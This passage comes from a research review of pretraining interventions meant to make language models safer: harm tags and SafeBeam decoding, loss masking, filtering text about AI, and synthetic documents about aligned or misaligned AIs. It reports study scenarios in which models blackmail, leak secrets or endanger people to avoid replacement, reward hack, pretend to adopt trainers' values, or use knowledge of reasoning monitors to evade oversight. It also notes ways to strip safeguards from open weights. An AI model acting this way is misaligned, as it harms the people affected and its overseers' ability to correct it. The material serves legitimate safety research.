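Maini and colleagues combined tagging, rewriting, and new text about refusing harmful requests. They scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 with both a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher score to miss fewer harmful documents. A Llama model then rewrote harmful documents in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

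The researchers used the worst documents, those scored 4 or 5, as the basis for dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles, which make the same point without the conversation.

They inserted the marker at random places inside harmful text, amounting to 5 per cent of its length, and never in safe text, whereas Korbak and colleagues put tags at the start of a passage. The model learns to predict the marker like any other token, so it should give the marker a probability of about 5 per cent in harmful text and almost zero in safe text.

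A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this probability to detect harmful continuations. It keeps several partial answers, extends each one by a token and checks how likely the marker is to come next. Suppose the marker's probability after four candidates is 4.8, 4.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent. SafeBeam discards the first two, even if they are the most natural continuations, and ranks the others by likelihood as usual. It always discards half, so even if all the candidates are harmful, it continues with those that look least harmful.

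To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers added them one at a time to 1.7-billion-parameter models. They instruction-tuned each model, including some refusal training, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
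| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags | about 8% |
| Raw text, with tags only in instruction tuning | about 30% |

All the models had attack success rates near zero before the mathematics fine-tuning. Differences appeared only after this ordinary further training had eroded the refusals learned in instruction tuning.

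Training on only the cleanest documents gave a result five points worse than training on raw text. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but it rests on a small difference, and a filter that keeps only score 0 is far stricter than one aimed at seriously harmful documents. The later rows are more convincing because the improvements are larger and all go in the same direction.

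Each row builds on the one before, so the size of a step depends partly on the order. Attack success fell by 10.2 points with rewriting, a further 8.5 with refusal dialogues and a further 5.1 with moral education. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but it was the smallest of the three steps. The score was lowest after it because it built on the other two. Two of these steps added text that demonstrates the wanted behaviour, which a developer could also do after deleting the harmful documents.

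The last step probably combines two changes, since the tags have most of their effect through SafeBeam. A user who downloads the weights can sample from the model without SafeBeam.

### Outside tests of the filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of two of these 1.7-billion-parameter models, an unfiltered baseline and one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They measured attack success on 250 harmful requests, using a grader that considered both whether the model tried to help and whether its answer would have worked.

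O'Brien and colleagues found the filtered model only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the baseline, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Both models held up fairly well against adversarial suffixes (strings that an algorithm optimises to break refusals) and disturbances of their internal activations. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly under fine-tuning in the biothreat experiments, worked well here.

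One possible reason the filtered model was weak against examples is that it had seen too little harmful text to recognise where they were leading. But O'Brien and colleagues describe the model only as filtered, so their test provides little evidence about the rewriting, refusal dialogues or tags. It supports the narrower finding in the second row of the ablation, that deletion alone does not make a model refuse reliably. O'Brien and colleagues caution against extending the result to large models.

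### Reading text without being trained to write it

Tagging and rewriting both train the model to predict text about the harmful subject. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) left toxic text in the input but changed the loss on the flagged words, a method they call SLUNG. One version masks the loss on those words, as Rathi and Radford did with medical terms. The model can still learn about an insult by predicting the harmless words after it.

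The other version uses an unlikelihood loss, −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the flagged word. If *p* is 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if *p* is 0.01, it is 0.01. Training therefore mainly lowers the probability of toxic words that the model was likely to produce, and has little effect on other toxic words.

The researchers started from OLMo 1B, an open model whose corpus had already gone through a toxicity filter, instead of pretraining from scratch. They repeated its last 4 billion training tokens with about 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit threads mixed in. A classifier rated the sentences in these threads. About 34 million tokens were in sentences rated definitely toxic, 81 million in sentences rated possibly toxic and the remaining 97 million in sentences rated not toxic.

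The SLUNG experiments measured recognition with a probe that separated toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's activations. Models trained with either version of SLUNG did better than a model trained normally on the same text, and they produced much less toxic output. A model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences was no better at recognising toxicity than the original model, so the improvement came from the toxic sentences.

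Unlikelihood training left the model worse at predicting ordinary Reddit text than masking did (perplexity 17.9 versus 17.1), probably because it also penalised harmless wording typical of the forum. Masking also worked better when the researchers increased the amount of toxic text.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the flagged words.

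| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The masked model gave about three quarters as many fully correct answers as the ordinarily trained one. It rarely wrote the name, even though the question contained it, and instead used "he" or "she" or left out the subject. This suits the researchers' aim of a model that can discuss copyrighted material without reproducing it. It would work poorly for a safety filter that masked only the names of dangerous substances, because the model would still learn much about them from the unmasked words. Wang and colleagues did not test how easily further training brings back the suppressed words.

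Masking a whole document, unlike masking part of one, leaves the model no words in it to learn from, so it amounts to deleting the document without adding other text in its place. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this to build the "filtered" baseline in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They kept harmful documents in the data stream and set the loss to zero on every token in them.

### When to begin

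All of these treatments could apply from the first token or start later. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared several starting points. The team used the rewriting, refusal and tagging data of Maini and colleagues, a group that overlaps with theirs, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The models trained on only safe text until the treated versions of harmful text were added, which happened at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never.

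| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Against adversarial suffixes | little difference | 20% to 60% |

Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe under ordinary sampling. This agrees with the earlier ablation, but the two results are hardly independent because the data and recipe were the same.

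SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it depends on a well-calibrated link between the tag and harmful text, and longer exposure to the tag strengthens that link. In line with this, a linear probe separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that saw tags from the beginning. It is less clear why a later start works better under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model first needs a stable grasp of language and the world, but they did not test this.

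The models that started earlier also saw more rewritten and refusal text, so timing and dose changed together. Sam and colleagues argue that the safest models were often in the middle of the range, which a simple effect of dose would not produce. But an optimal dose would produce that pattern, much like the peak at 10 per cent in the experiments with 4chan text.

The dose may also explain a difference in factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a quiz of general facts, accuracy was 12.7 per cent for the model that started at once, 10.0 for the start at 20 per cent, 5.8 for the start at 60 per cent and 6.0 for the safe-only model. The average over seven tests moved by less than two points. The rewriting is meant to preserve facts, while a safe-only corpus would leave gaps on wars, crimes and politicians, which come up often in the quiz.

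Minder and colleagues used a language model to write short first-person comments, guided by a written list of values, and inserted them into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was not. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on them only in midtraining, where the loss excluded the surrounding documents, which the model had already trained on. These two models therefore received the same dose, because they trained on exactly the same set of tokens and differed only in the order. A third model trained on the comments at both points.

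The best time to add comments depended on the goal. Comments from the start of training made the models follow the written values more closely and choose the less harmful option more often in moral dilemmas about AI systems, which the training had never targeted. Comments in midtraining alone had little effect on either, but they protected against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) at least as well as comments throughout training did. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in later training.

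On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the number of tokens per parameter changed too. The benefit shrank when the later fine-tuning did not match the style of the comments.

The late conditions in the two studies differ in what the models had already seen, which helps to reconcile their results. Sam and colleagues' models had trained on no harmful documents before their late start, so they learned about harm late and with guidance. Minder and colleagues' midtraining model had already trained on all of them without commentary, so it had to revise something it had learned. A late start may well be less of a disadvantage in the first case.

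For knowledge, the evidence favours starting early, since Rathi and Radford's masking of medical text lost most of its effect when it began partway through pretraining. By then the model has already learned some of the facts, and careful framing afterwards does not remove them.

### Which treatment suits which goal

Wang and colleagues object to tags because the model still learns to produce harmful text, and the developer only holds it back afterwards. Anyone who can manipulate the tag can remove that restraint, which matters most for models with open weights. The objection applies equally to SafeBeam, since an attacker can leave it switched off. It applies less to rewritten text, because the model never trained on the original wording, although rewritten text is often tagged too.

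The argument against deletion is that it leaves a model worse at recognising harm. The evidence comes almost entirely from toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. In the SLUNG experiment, a model had to read toxic sentences to get better at spotting them. In the ablation and its follow-up, the models trained only on safe text were the most likely to comply with harmful requests. This is a good reason to keep the text in tagged, rewritten or masked form for a content moderator, or for a chatbot whose weights the company keeps private.

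None of these studies measured what a model learns about weapons or pathogens from a tagged or rewritten corpus, but it is fairly clear from how the methods work. Conditional training teaches the model everything in the flagged text. Rewriting is designed to keep the facts, so a virology paper with warnings added would still teach virology unless the rewriter removed the technical detail. Masking gives some protection, but less than hiding the flagged tokens from the model completely, as Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests on medical text showed.

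A company that keeps its weights private might still consider tags for dangerous knowledge, because only the company could choose the tag. But Korbak and colleagues' adversary, working only through prompts, got steadily more bad output from every tagged model. An occasional lapse by a chatbot that is supposed to be polite produces an offensive sentence, whereas one successful prompt to a model that has learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous could release the information the tag was meant to hold back.

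Developers can also combine the treatments, since they mostly suit different documents. A developer could delete specialised papers on enhancing pathogens and keep hate speech with tags or comments. Documents that belong to both groups would be harder to handle, such as an extremist manual that mixes propaganda with technical instructions. Rewriting could keep the account of the ideology and drop the instructions, but only if the rewriting model could reliably distinguish the two.

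## Text about AI removed and added

Minder and colleagues' comments changed how models answered moral dilemmas about AI systems. Text that describes AI directly might matter more, because developers usually tell a chatbot that it is an AI assistant. Web corpora contain plenty of such text, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on models that deceive their testers.

### The idea of self-fulfilling misalignment

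A base model continues a text in a way that its training corpus makes likely. If a story says that engineers are about to switch off a powerful AI, the likely continuation depends on what AIs did in similar stories, and in many of those stories the AI resists. A chatbot that learns from its prompt that it is an AI facing replacement may draw on the same stories.

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model pretrained to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies at a small scale, and only then ask AI companies to try them in large training runs. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he still called the idea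 "pretty hypothetical".

Shorter training runs had already produced some similar evidence. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), documents claiming that language models often reward hack (exploit flaws in how their work is scored) made models do it more, and documents claiming the opposite made them do it less.

Others, including the AI Futures Project, doubt that the effect matters much. Some readers of the group's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which advanced AIs deceive their developers, objected that publishing such a story could help to bring it about. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

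There is also the theoretical objection that an AI pursuing almost any goal over a long period has reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources, whether or not it has read about an AI doing so. Removing such stories from the corpus would then prevent imitation of fictional AIs but leave this other source of danger. Both could contribute to power-seeking, and a model pretrained without the stories would help to separate them. Any power-seeking it showed could not come from imitating fictional AIs, though it might still come from imitating ambitious people.

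### Four models and a blocklist

Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled pretraining test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. Tice and Radmard work at Geodesic Research, a research group in Cambridge. They posted the study in January 2026 and revised it in February, and it later appeared as a poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

The main comparison uses four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The unfiltered model is the baseline that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained for their biothreat experiments, with a new midtraining mixture. This mixture includes a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach every model the test format. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most text about AI from the corpus. The other two models trained on the unfiltered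 corpus plus about 1 per cent of synthetic text. One model's synthetic text described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

Some terms on the blocklist remove a document on their own, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF" (a method of training models on human ratings). Others remove a document only when a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", appears anywhere in the same text as a word with a negative meaning, such as "dangerous" or "kills". A review of a robot vacuum cleaner that calls a loose cable dangerous would match. "Transformer", the name of the network type behind most language models, removes a document by itself, so the blocklist may also have removed pages about electrical transformers.

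This list flagged 9.30 per cent of pretraining data and 7.88 per cent of midtraining data. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged text by sampling again from the text that remained, so only 453.5 billion of the filtered model's 500 billion pretraining tokens were distinct. They accepted many false positives to get high recall, and they consider the list unsuitable for a production model. They built it by hand until it caught all 230 documents they had labelled as describing AIs or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people, so its perfect recall on those documents is expected. The share of such text it missed on the wider web is unknown.

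### Documents written from the test questions

Claude Opus 4.5 used texts about AI risk to write the test's 4,174 short scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its own successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to evaluators to follow the developers. The misaligned option in each scenario would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by giving it more resources or protecting it from changes.

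Of the scenarios, 2,671 draw on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, and the other 1,503 draw on ten chapters of a textbook on AI safety.

Language models wrote the synthetic text directly from the article questions. They received a question, the option the AI chose and the option it rejected, and wrote a document explaining the choice without quoting either option. The documents took forms such as research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction. Each question led to about 2,800 documents in which the AI behaves well and a similar number in which it behaves badly, with roughly 2 million tokens of each kind.

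The researchers generated no documents from the textbook questions, so these test whether the lesson carries over to new scenarios.

### What the base models chose

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned text added | 9% | 6% |

*Share of questions on which the base model chose the misaligned option. Guessing scores 50.*

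Each figure is an average over eight versions of the prompt, which combine four wordings with both orders of the options. The standard errors are 2 points or less, but they measure only variation across prompts, since each condition had a single pretraining run.

Guessing scores 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent is weak evidence that it leans towards misbehaviour. The correction for guessing used on the weapons questions suggests that this model preferred the aligned option on 10 per cent of the questions and guessed on the rest. The figure is 38 per cent for the filtered model and 82 per cent for the one trained with added aligned text. However, a model that firmly preferred the misaligned option on 45 questions out of 100 would also score 45 per cent. The average rate can't distinguish firm preferences from guesses, but firm preferences would stay the same if the wording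 or order changed.

By the same measure, the model trained with misaligned text has no preference, since its rate is only at the level of chance. Adding that text raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions but did not raise it on the textbook questions.

The filtered model's result is harder to explain as guessing. A model that had only learned less about AI should drift towards 50 per cent, but this one moved 14 and 18 points away from it. That fits the hypothesis, since the aligned options resemble how a conscientious employee behaves, which a model can learn from ordinary text about people. But the filter removed nearly a tenth of the corpus, not just text about dangerous AI. The removed text included neutral news about AI and many pages on software, biology and military matters, and repeated text took its place. The unfiltered model was also pretrained for an earlier project,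 so the two runs may differ in small ways unrelated to the filter.

A control model trained with random documents removed would show how much of the 14 points comes from repetition and run-to-run variation. A second model, trained without accounts of misbehaving AI but with neutral text about AI, would show whether the effect comes from negative portrayals in particular. The researchers estimate that each model would cost about $35,000, so a well-funded group could afford both.

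The added aligned text had the largest effect, but for the article questions the model had in effect read thousands of worked answers. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions is therefore more informative, since it shows that the effect extended to scenarios for which the researchers generated no documents. It does not show that the effect extended very far, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both deal mainly with oversight, deception and the pursuit of power.

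The wording of the options may also help models pick the aligned one. In many of the printed examples, the AI in the aligned option reports something to its overseers "even though" doing so has a drawback, while the misaligned option gives a reason beginning with "since". A model that had read millions of documents about AIs reporting to their overseers could pick the aligned option without weighing the scenario. O'Brien and colleagues check for such shortcuts by showing models the options without the questions, and the same check would work here.

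### After post-training

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, based on the recipe for OLMo 3, an open model. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO, and both stages included examples of safe behaviour.

They also trained versions with the synthetic text added only late in training. For some, they spread about 500 million tokens of it through midtraining. For others, they put the same amount in an extra billion tokens after midtraining, so it made up half of the last text those models were trained on.

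| Added text | When | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| None, corpus filtered | | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned | Last billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned | Midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
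| Aligned | Last billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

*Misaligned choices on the article questions, in per cent. The prompt in the last column tells the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.*

Most of the benefit of the aligned text remained after post-training. With the prompt, the model that read this text throughout training chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Without the prompt, the rate for the model that read aligned text was 13 per cent, up from 9 per cent before post-training. Tice and colleagues suspect that the safety examples did not suit the test, because they deal mostly with requests for dangerous or toxic material, while the test is about AIs that deceive or seek power.

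Most of the filter's benefit disappeared, leaving a gap of only 4 points. But the gap depends on whether the prompt calls the model an AI. When the prompt was only "You are an AI assistant", the rate for the unfiltered model, which had been trained on text about AI, rose from 35 to 41 per cent on the article questions and from 29 to 39 per cent on the textbook ones. The filtered model's rates moved by about a point. This may be the study's best evidence for the hypothesis, because the questions were the same and only the label changed.

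The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline. OLMo 2 7B, a released model of similar size, chose the misaligned option 17 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 8 per cent with the longer one. It was trained without the synthetic documents, although it differs from these models in many other ways. Better post-training could perhaps produce much of the same improvement as the aligned text.

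### The model that read about bad AIs

After post-training, the model that read misaligned text throughout pretraining was better aligned than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Its misalignment rate fell from 51 to 27 per cent in post-training, and to 21 per cent with the prompt. The researchers point to Li and colleagues' experiment, in which exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to correct.

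This explanation is plausible. The synthetic documents discuss the choice between two courses of action at length, so a model trained on billions of tokens of them has already learned what the scenarios are about, and post-training might only need to reverse which action it favors. But the versions trained on misaligned text late in pretraining had also been trained on discussions of these choices, and they stayed about 10 points above the unfiltered model after the same post-training. They were trained on a tenth as much of this text, and more recently, and either difference might matter.

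Another oddity makes the result harder to trust. The misalignment rate of the model trained on misaligned text throughout dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation and found no obvious error in their set-up. Each condition had only one run, so a quirk of that run could account for both surprises.

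The late additions are better evidence that models can learn bad conduct from documents. Among base models, adding misaligned text to the last billion tokens raised the rate of misaligned answers to 73.5 per cent on the article questions and 68 per cent on the textbook questions. Guessing would not produce rates that high, so the models had acquired a preference for the misaligned option.

### Adding the text late

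Late addition has a practical advantage, because a developer can apply it to an existing base model. Generating a billion synthetic tokens with commercial models cost only about $500. This weakens an objection reported in *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a review of the debate. According to the review, an earlier group found that models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour but still dismissed changes to pretraining as "not particularly cost-effective and feasible".

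The best time to add the text depended on whether the researchers tested the models before or after post-training. In base models, text added later changed the answers more. After post-training, adding aligned text throughout pretraining did best at 13 per cent, adding it in the last billion tokens came close at 15, and adding it in midtraining was clearly worse at 24. These comparisons mix timing with quantity, since the models trained on the text throughout got about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens and the others about 500 million.

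The last two models did train on the same amount of synthetic text, and placing it at the very end worked better. Concentration, as well as recency, may explain this, because the synthetic text made up half of the training data in that final stretch and only 1 per cent in midtraining.

The effects also persisted after further ordinary training. The researchers fine-tuned the post-trained models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, as a downstream user might do with no bad intent, and the misalignment rates stayed roughly the same. The pretrained tendencies did not resurface in this experiment, although earlier work had suggested they would.

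### Filtering as well as adding

Tice and colleagues also tested filtering combined with added text. With aligned text throughout pretraining, filtering lowered the base model's rate on the article questions from 9.2 to 4.2 per cent. After post-training, the filtered version scored 15.6 per cent and the unfiltered one 13.2, but with the longer prompt the filtered version scored lower, at 7.3 per cent against 9.3. Differences this small and inconsistent give little reason to delete a tenth of a corpus, and the researchers don't think the gain justifies the effort and the lost text.

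The researchers do see a use for narrower filters. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when people are watching it. Because this is knowledge rather than a tendency, adding stories about honest AIs would not remove it. The researchers suggest keeping most discussion of AI, adding context to accounts of misbehaviour, and deleting only text that would help a model evade its overseers.

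The loss in general ability is modest on average but uneven. Across seven tests, the unfiltered post-trained model averaged 49 per cent, the filtered one 48, and the models with aligned text 45 to 47. The version trained on aligned text throughout fell from 66 to 55 per cent on PIQA, where guessing scores 50, and from 85 to 74 on an easy science exam. The two late versions kept their science scores but fell from 53 to 47 per cent on MMLU, losing about a fifth of their margin above guessing.

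Part of this is probably random variation between training runs. When the researchers combined filtering with aligned text throughout, the drop on PIQA disappeared, but the score on school mathematics problems fell from 35 to 24 per cent. A drop caused by the added text should appear on the same tests each time.

### Personality tests and emergent misalignment

The researchers gave the models a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions to see whether the added text had changed more than their answers to safety questions. The test covers the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One question asks whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business as revenge, and the answer choices range from suggesting a calm conversation to hacking the business.

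The base model with aligned text scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned text. The Big Five scores barely changed, and post-training removed most of the Dark Triad differences. The filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one on the Dark Triad traits. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI should behave and answered closer to chance. That explanation does not fit easily with the results on the safety questions, where the same model moved away from chance.

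Fiction also did little. The researchers tried classic novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented symbol. Both worked much less well than the synthetic documents when the model acted as an AI assistant. Prompting the model to act as the invented character lowered its misaligned rate compared with the unfiltered model, so a model can learn expectations about a persona other than "AI assistant". Novels may have had less effect because most of their words go to plot and scenery. The synthetic documents were also much closer to the test questions, which the researchers concede may be the main reason they worked better.

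A harder test used emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers fine-tuned each of the four main models on subtly dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended total censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

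The aligned text may have given no protection because the bad behaviour came from text about people rather than AI. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* describes OpenAI research that traced emergent misalignment to pretraining documents about people such as war criminals and misogynists. Neither filtering out text about AI nor adding the synthetic documents would do much about those documents.

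### A choice in a quiz

Tice and colleagues measured how models choose between two options spelled out in a question. To check that the options were clear, they put the questions to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when prompted to answer as a misaligned AI.

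This confirms that a capable model can recognise the intended answers. One with bad intentions could therefore get a perfect score, so the test would reveal little about the systems that cause most concern. For 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are too weak to carry out a multi-step deception, the score is probably a fair measure of how they predict an AI will behave. It doesn't show whether a stronger model would act on such predictions during a long task with tools, where nobody points out the temptation.

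The researchers accept these limits and suggest another way early expectations could matter, though they have not tested it. A model that begins post-training with bad goals might pretend to adopt its trainers' values to keep its own, while a model that begins close to the intended values would have less reason to pretend.

### A larger model at OpenAI

Korbak, who had led the early work on tags, and colleagues tested the synthetic documents on a larger model in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). They trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another copy on the same amount of the misaligned ones. A third copy got neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, so that any difference in behaviour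 would come from the documents.

On the two-option questions, the model trained with aligned documents scored best and the one trained with misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, smaller still on the textbook questions, and all three models scored much better overall.

They then gave the models seven conversational tests, including compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On five, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved similarly. Those trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail scenario, while those trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Tests in which the models acted as agents, for instance on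 programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, showed no consistent difference between the three.

In every conversational test, models trained on either kind of document did as well as or better than the model trained on neither, which resembles the original study's surprising result with misaligned text. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds make misalignment more salient to a model, which may help later training correct it. But the third model was trained on no extra text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the documents' subject from the effect of extra training on synthetic articles. Training a copy on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would separate the two.

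The OpenAI experiment is the closest thing to a replication. It confirms the effect on the questions but casts doubt on how far it extends. The original claim could still hold, because OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, and in the original study the effect lasted best when the text was added throughout pretraining. OpenAI's researchers also mention that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that models might behave better in tests because the documents taught them to recognise tests. The experiment did not include a filtered model, so the claim that removing text about AI makes models better aligned still depends on the original pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models.

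### Documents followed by demonstrations

Later training may determine whether such documents affect a model's behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explain a model specification, a statement of how a developer wants its model to behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations that followed the specification.

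In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on identical conversations expressing preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy was first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of American things. The first copy then tended to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers on politics. The conversations were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one the model learned.

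In the safety experiment, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Documents and conversations together lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B, two open models with 32 billion parameters. Without the documents, conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result.

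This helps to reconcile the OpenAI result with the original one. OpenAI's models had no safety training after the documents, so they were trained on the explanation without the demonstrations. Documents alone did little for the 32-billion-parameter models too. However, Li and Wichers' team focused their specification on self-preservation and goal protection, which the email scenario tests. With enough example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B also reached nearly zero harmful actions without any documents, so their advantage may shrink for developers who do a lot of later training.

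*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) gives reason for caution about how deeply models learn such lessons. When models learned to reward hack, their misalignment rose on other tests. Training prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable prevented most of this increase. The researchers then tried to get the same protection with synthetic documents teaching the model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model held this belief under direct questioning, in debate and against prompts written to dislodge it, but the belief did not prevent the wider misalignment.

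## What filtered models still know about people and AI

The experiments with text about AI tested which action a model expects an AI to choose. Some researchers want to go further and build systems that know very little about people or about their own situation. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue for caution about "human models", by which they mean anything in a system that predicts or imitates people's preferences, approval or thinking.

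Their main argument is that a system's work is harder to check when the system knows a lot about its reviewers. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network and the human reviewers like the design. If the system has learned a lot about transport and nothing about reviewers, their approval is good evidence that the network would work. If it has also learned what reviewers find convincing, they may approve some designs for that reason alone. Similarly, a teacher learns less from an exam mark when the student has studied past exams instead of the subject. Good psychological knowledge would also help a faulty system manipulate people or hide its activity from them.

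Kumar and Garrabrant themselves note that it is hard to specify a useful task for a system that knows nothing about the people who want it done, and that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. They add that a system also learns about the people who closely supervise it, so a developer who wanted to keep it ignorant might have to give up much of that supervision.

Language models are unpromising candidates for an AI that knows little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. They also think developers should build AI that models people either very well or not at all, so their argument gives little reason to use a filter that removes only part of this knowledge.

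### Facts, skills and an expected role

"Knowing about people" and "knowing about AI" each cover several things, and a filter need not affect them equally.

| What a model might lose | Example | Text that teaches it | Nearest matched experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that documents state | What psychologists mean by "anchoring" | Documents on the subject | Filters for biothreat, medical and astronomy text |
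| Skills spread through all text | Working out that someone who missed the news will act on old information | Almost any text with people in it | None |
| An expected role | How "an AI assistant" reacts to being switched off | Stories and news about AI, then assistant training | The filter for text about AI |

Filtering can remove factual knowledge: the strong biothreat filter that O'Brien and colleagues built reduced their model to chance on one test. There is little evidence on whether it also removes facts about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues designed their blocklist to remove most discussion of AI while leaving basic knowledge of it intact, but their main results don't include a test of that knowledge. After post-training, the filtered and unfiltered models both scored 53 per cent on MMLU, but only about a hundred of its questions are on machine learning, so a filtered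 model could fail most of them with hardly any effect on its total score.

The false belief task is the usual test of whether a model can track what someone believes. In an invented example, Sam puts a book in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ana then moves the book to a shelf. After "Sam looks for the book in the", a model that tracks what Sam knows should assign a higher probability to "drawer" than to "shelf". In the control story, Sam watches Ana move the book, so "shelf" should be more likely.

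Trott, Taylor and Jones (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on false belief reasoning. Only 14 of them (34 per cent) were sensitive to what the character was implied to know, and people were more sensitive than the models. Both people and models attributed false beliefs more readily after "Sam thinks the book is in the" than after "Sam looks in the". The human bias was within the range found in the models, so patterns in language could account for it. Writers presumably use "thinks" in every kind of text when the thought may be wrong, so a filter aimed at psychology would leave this pattern in place.

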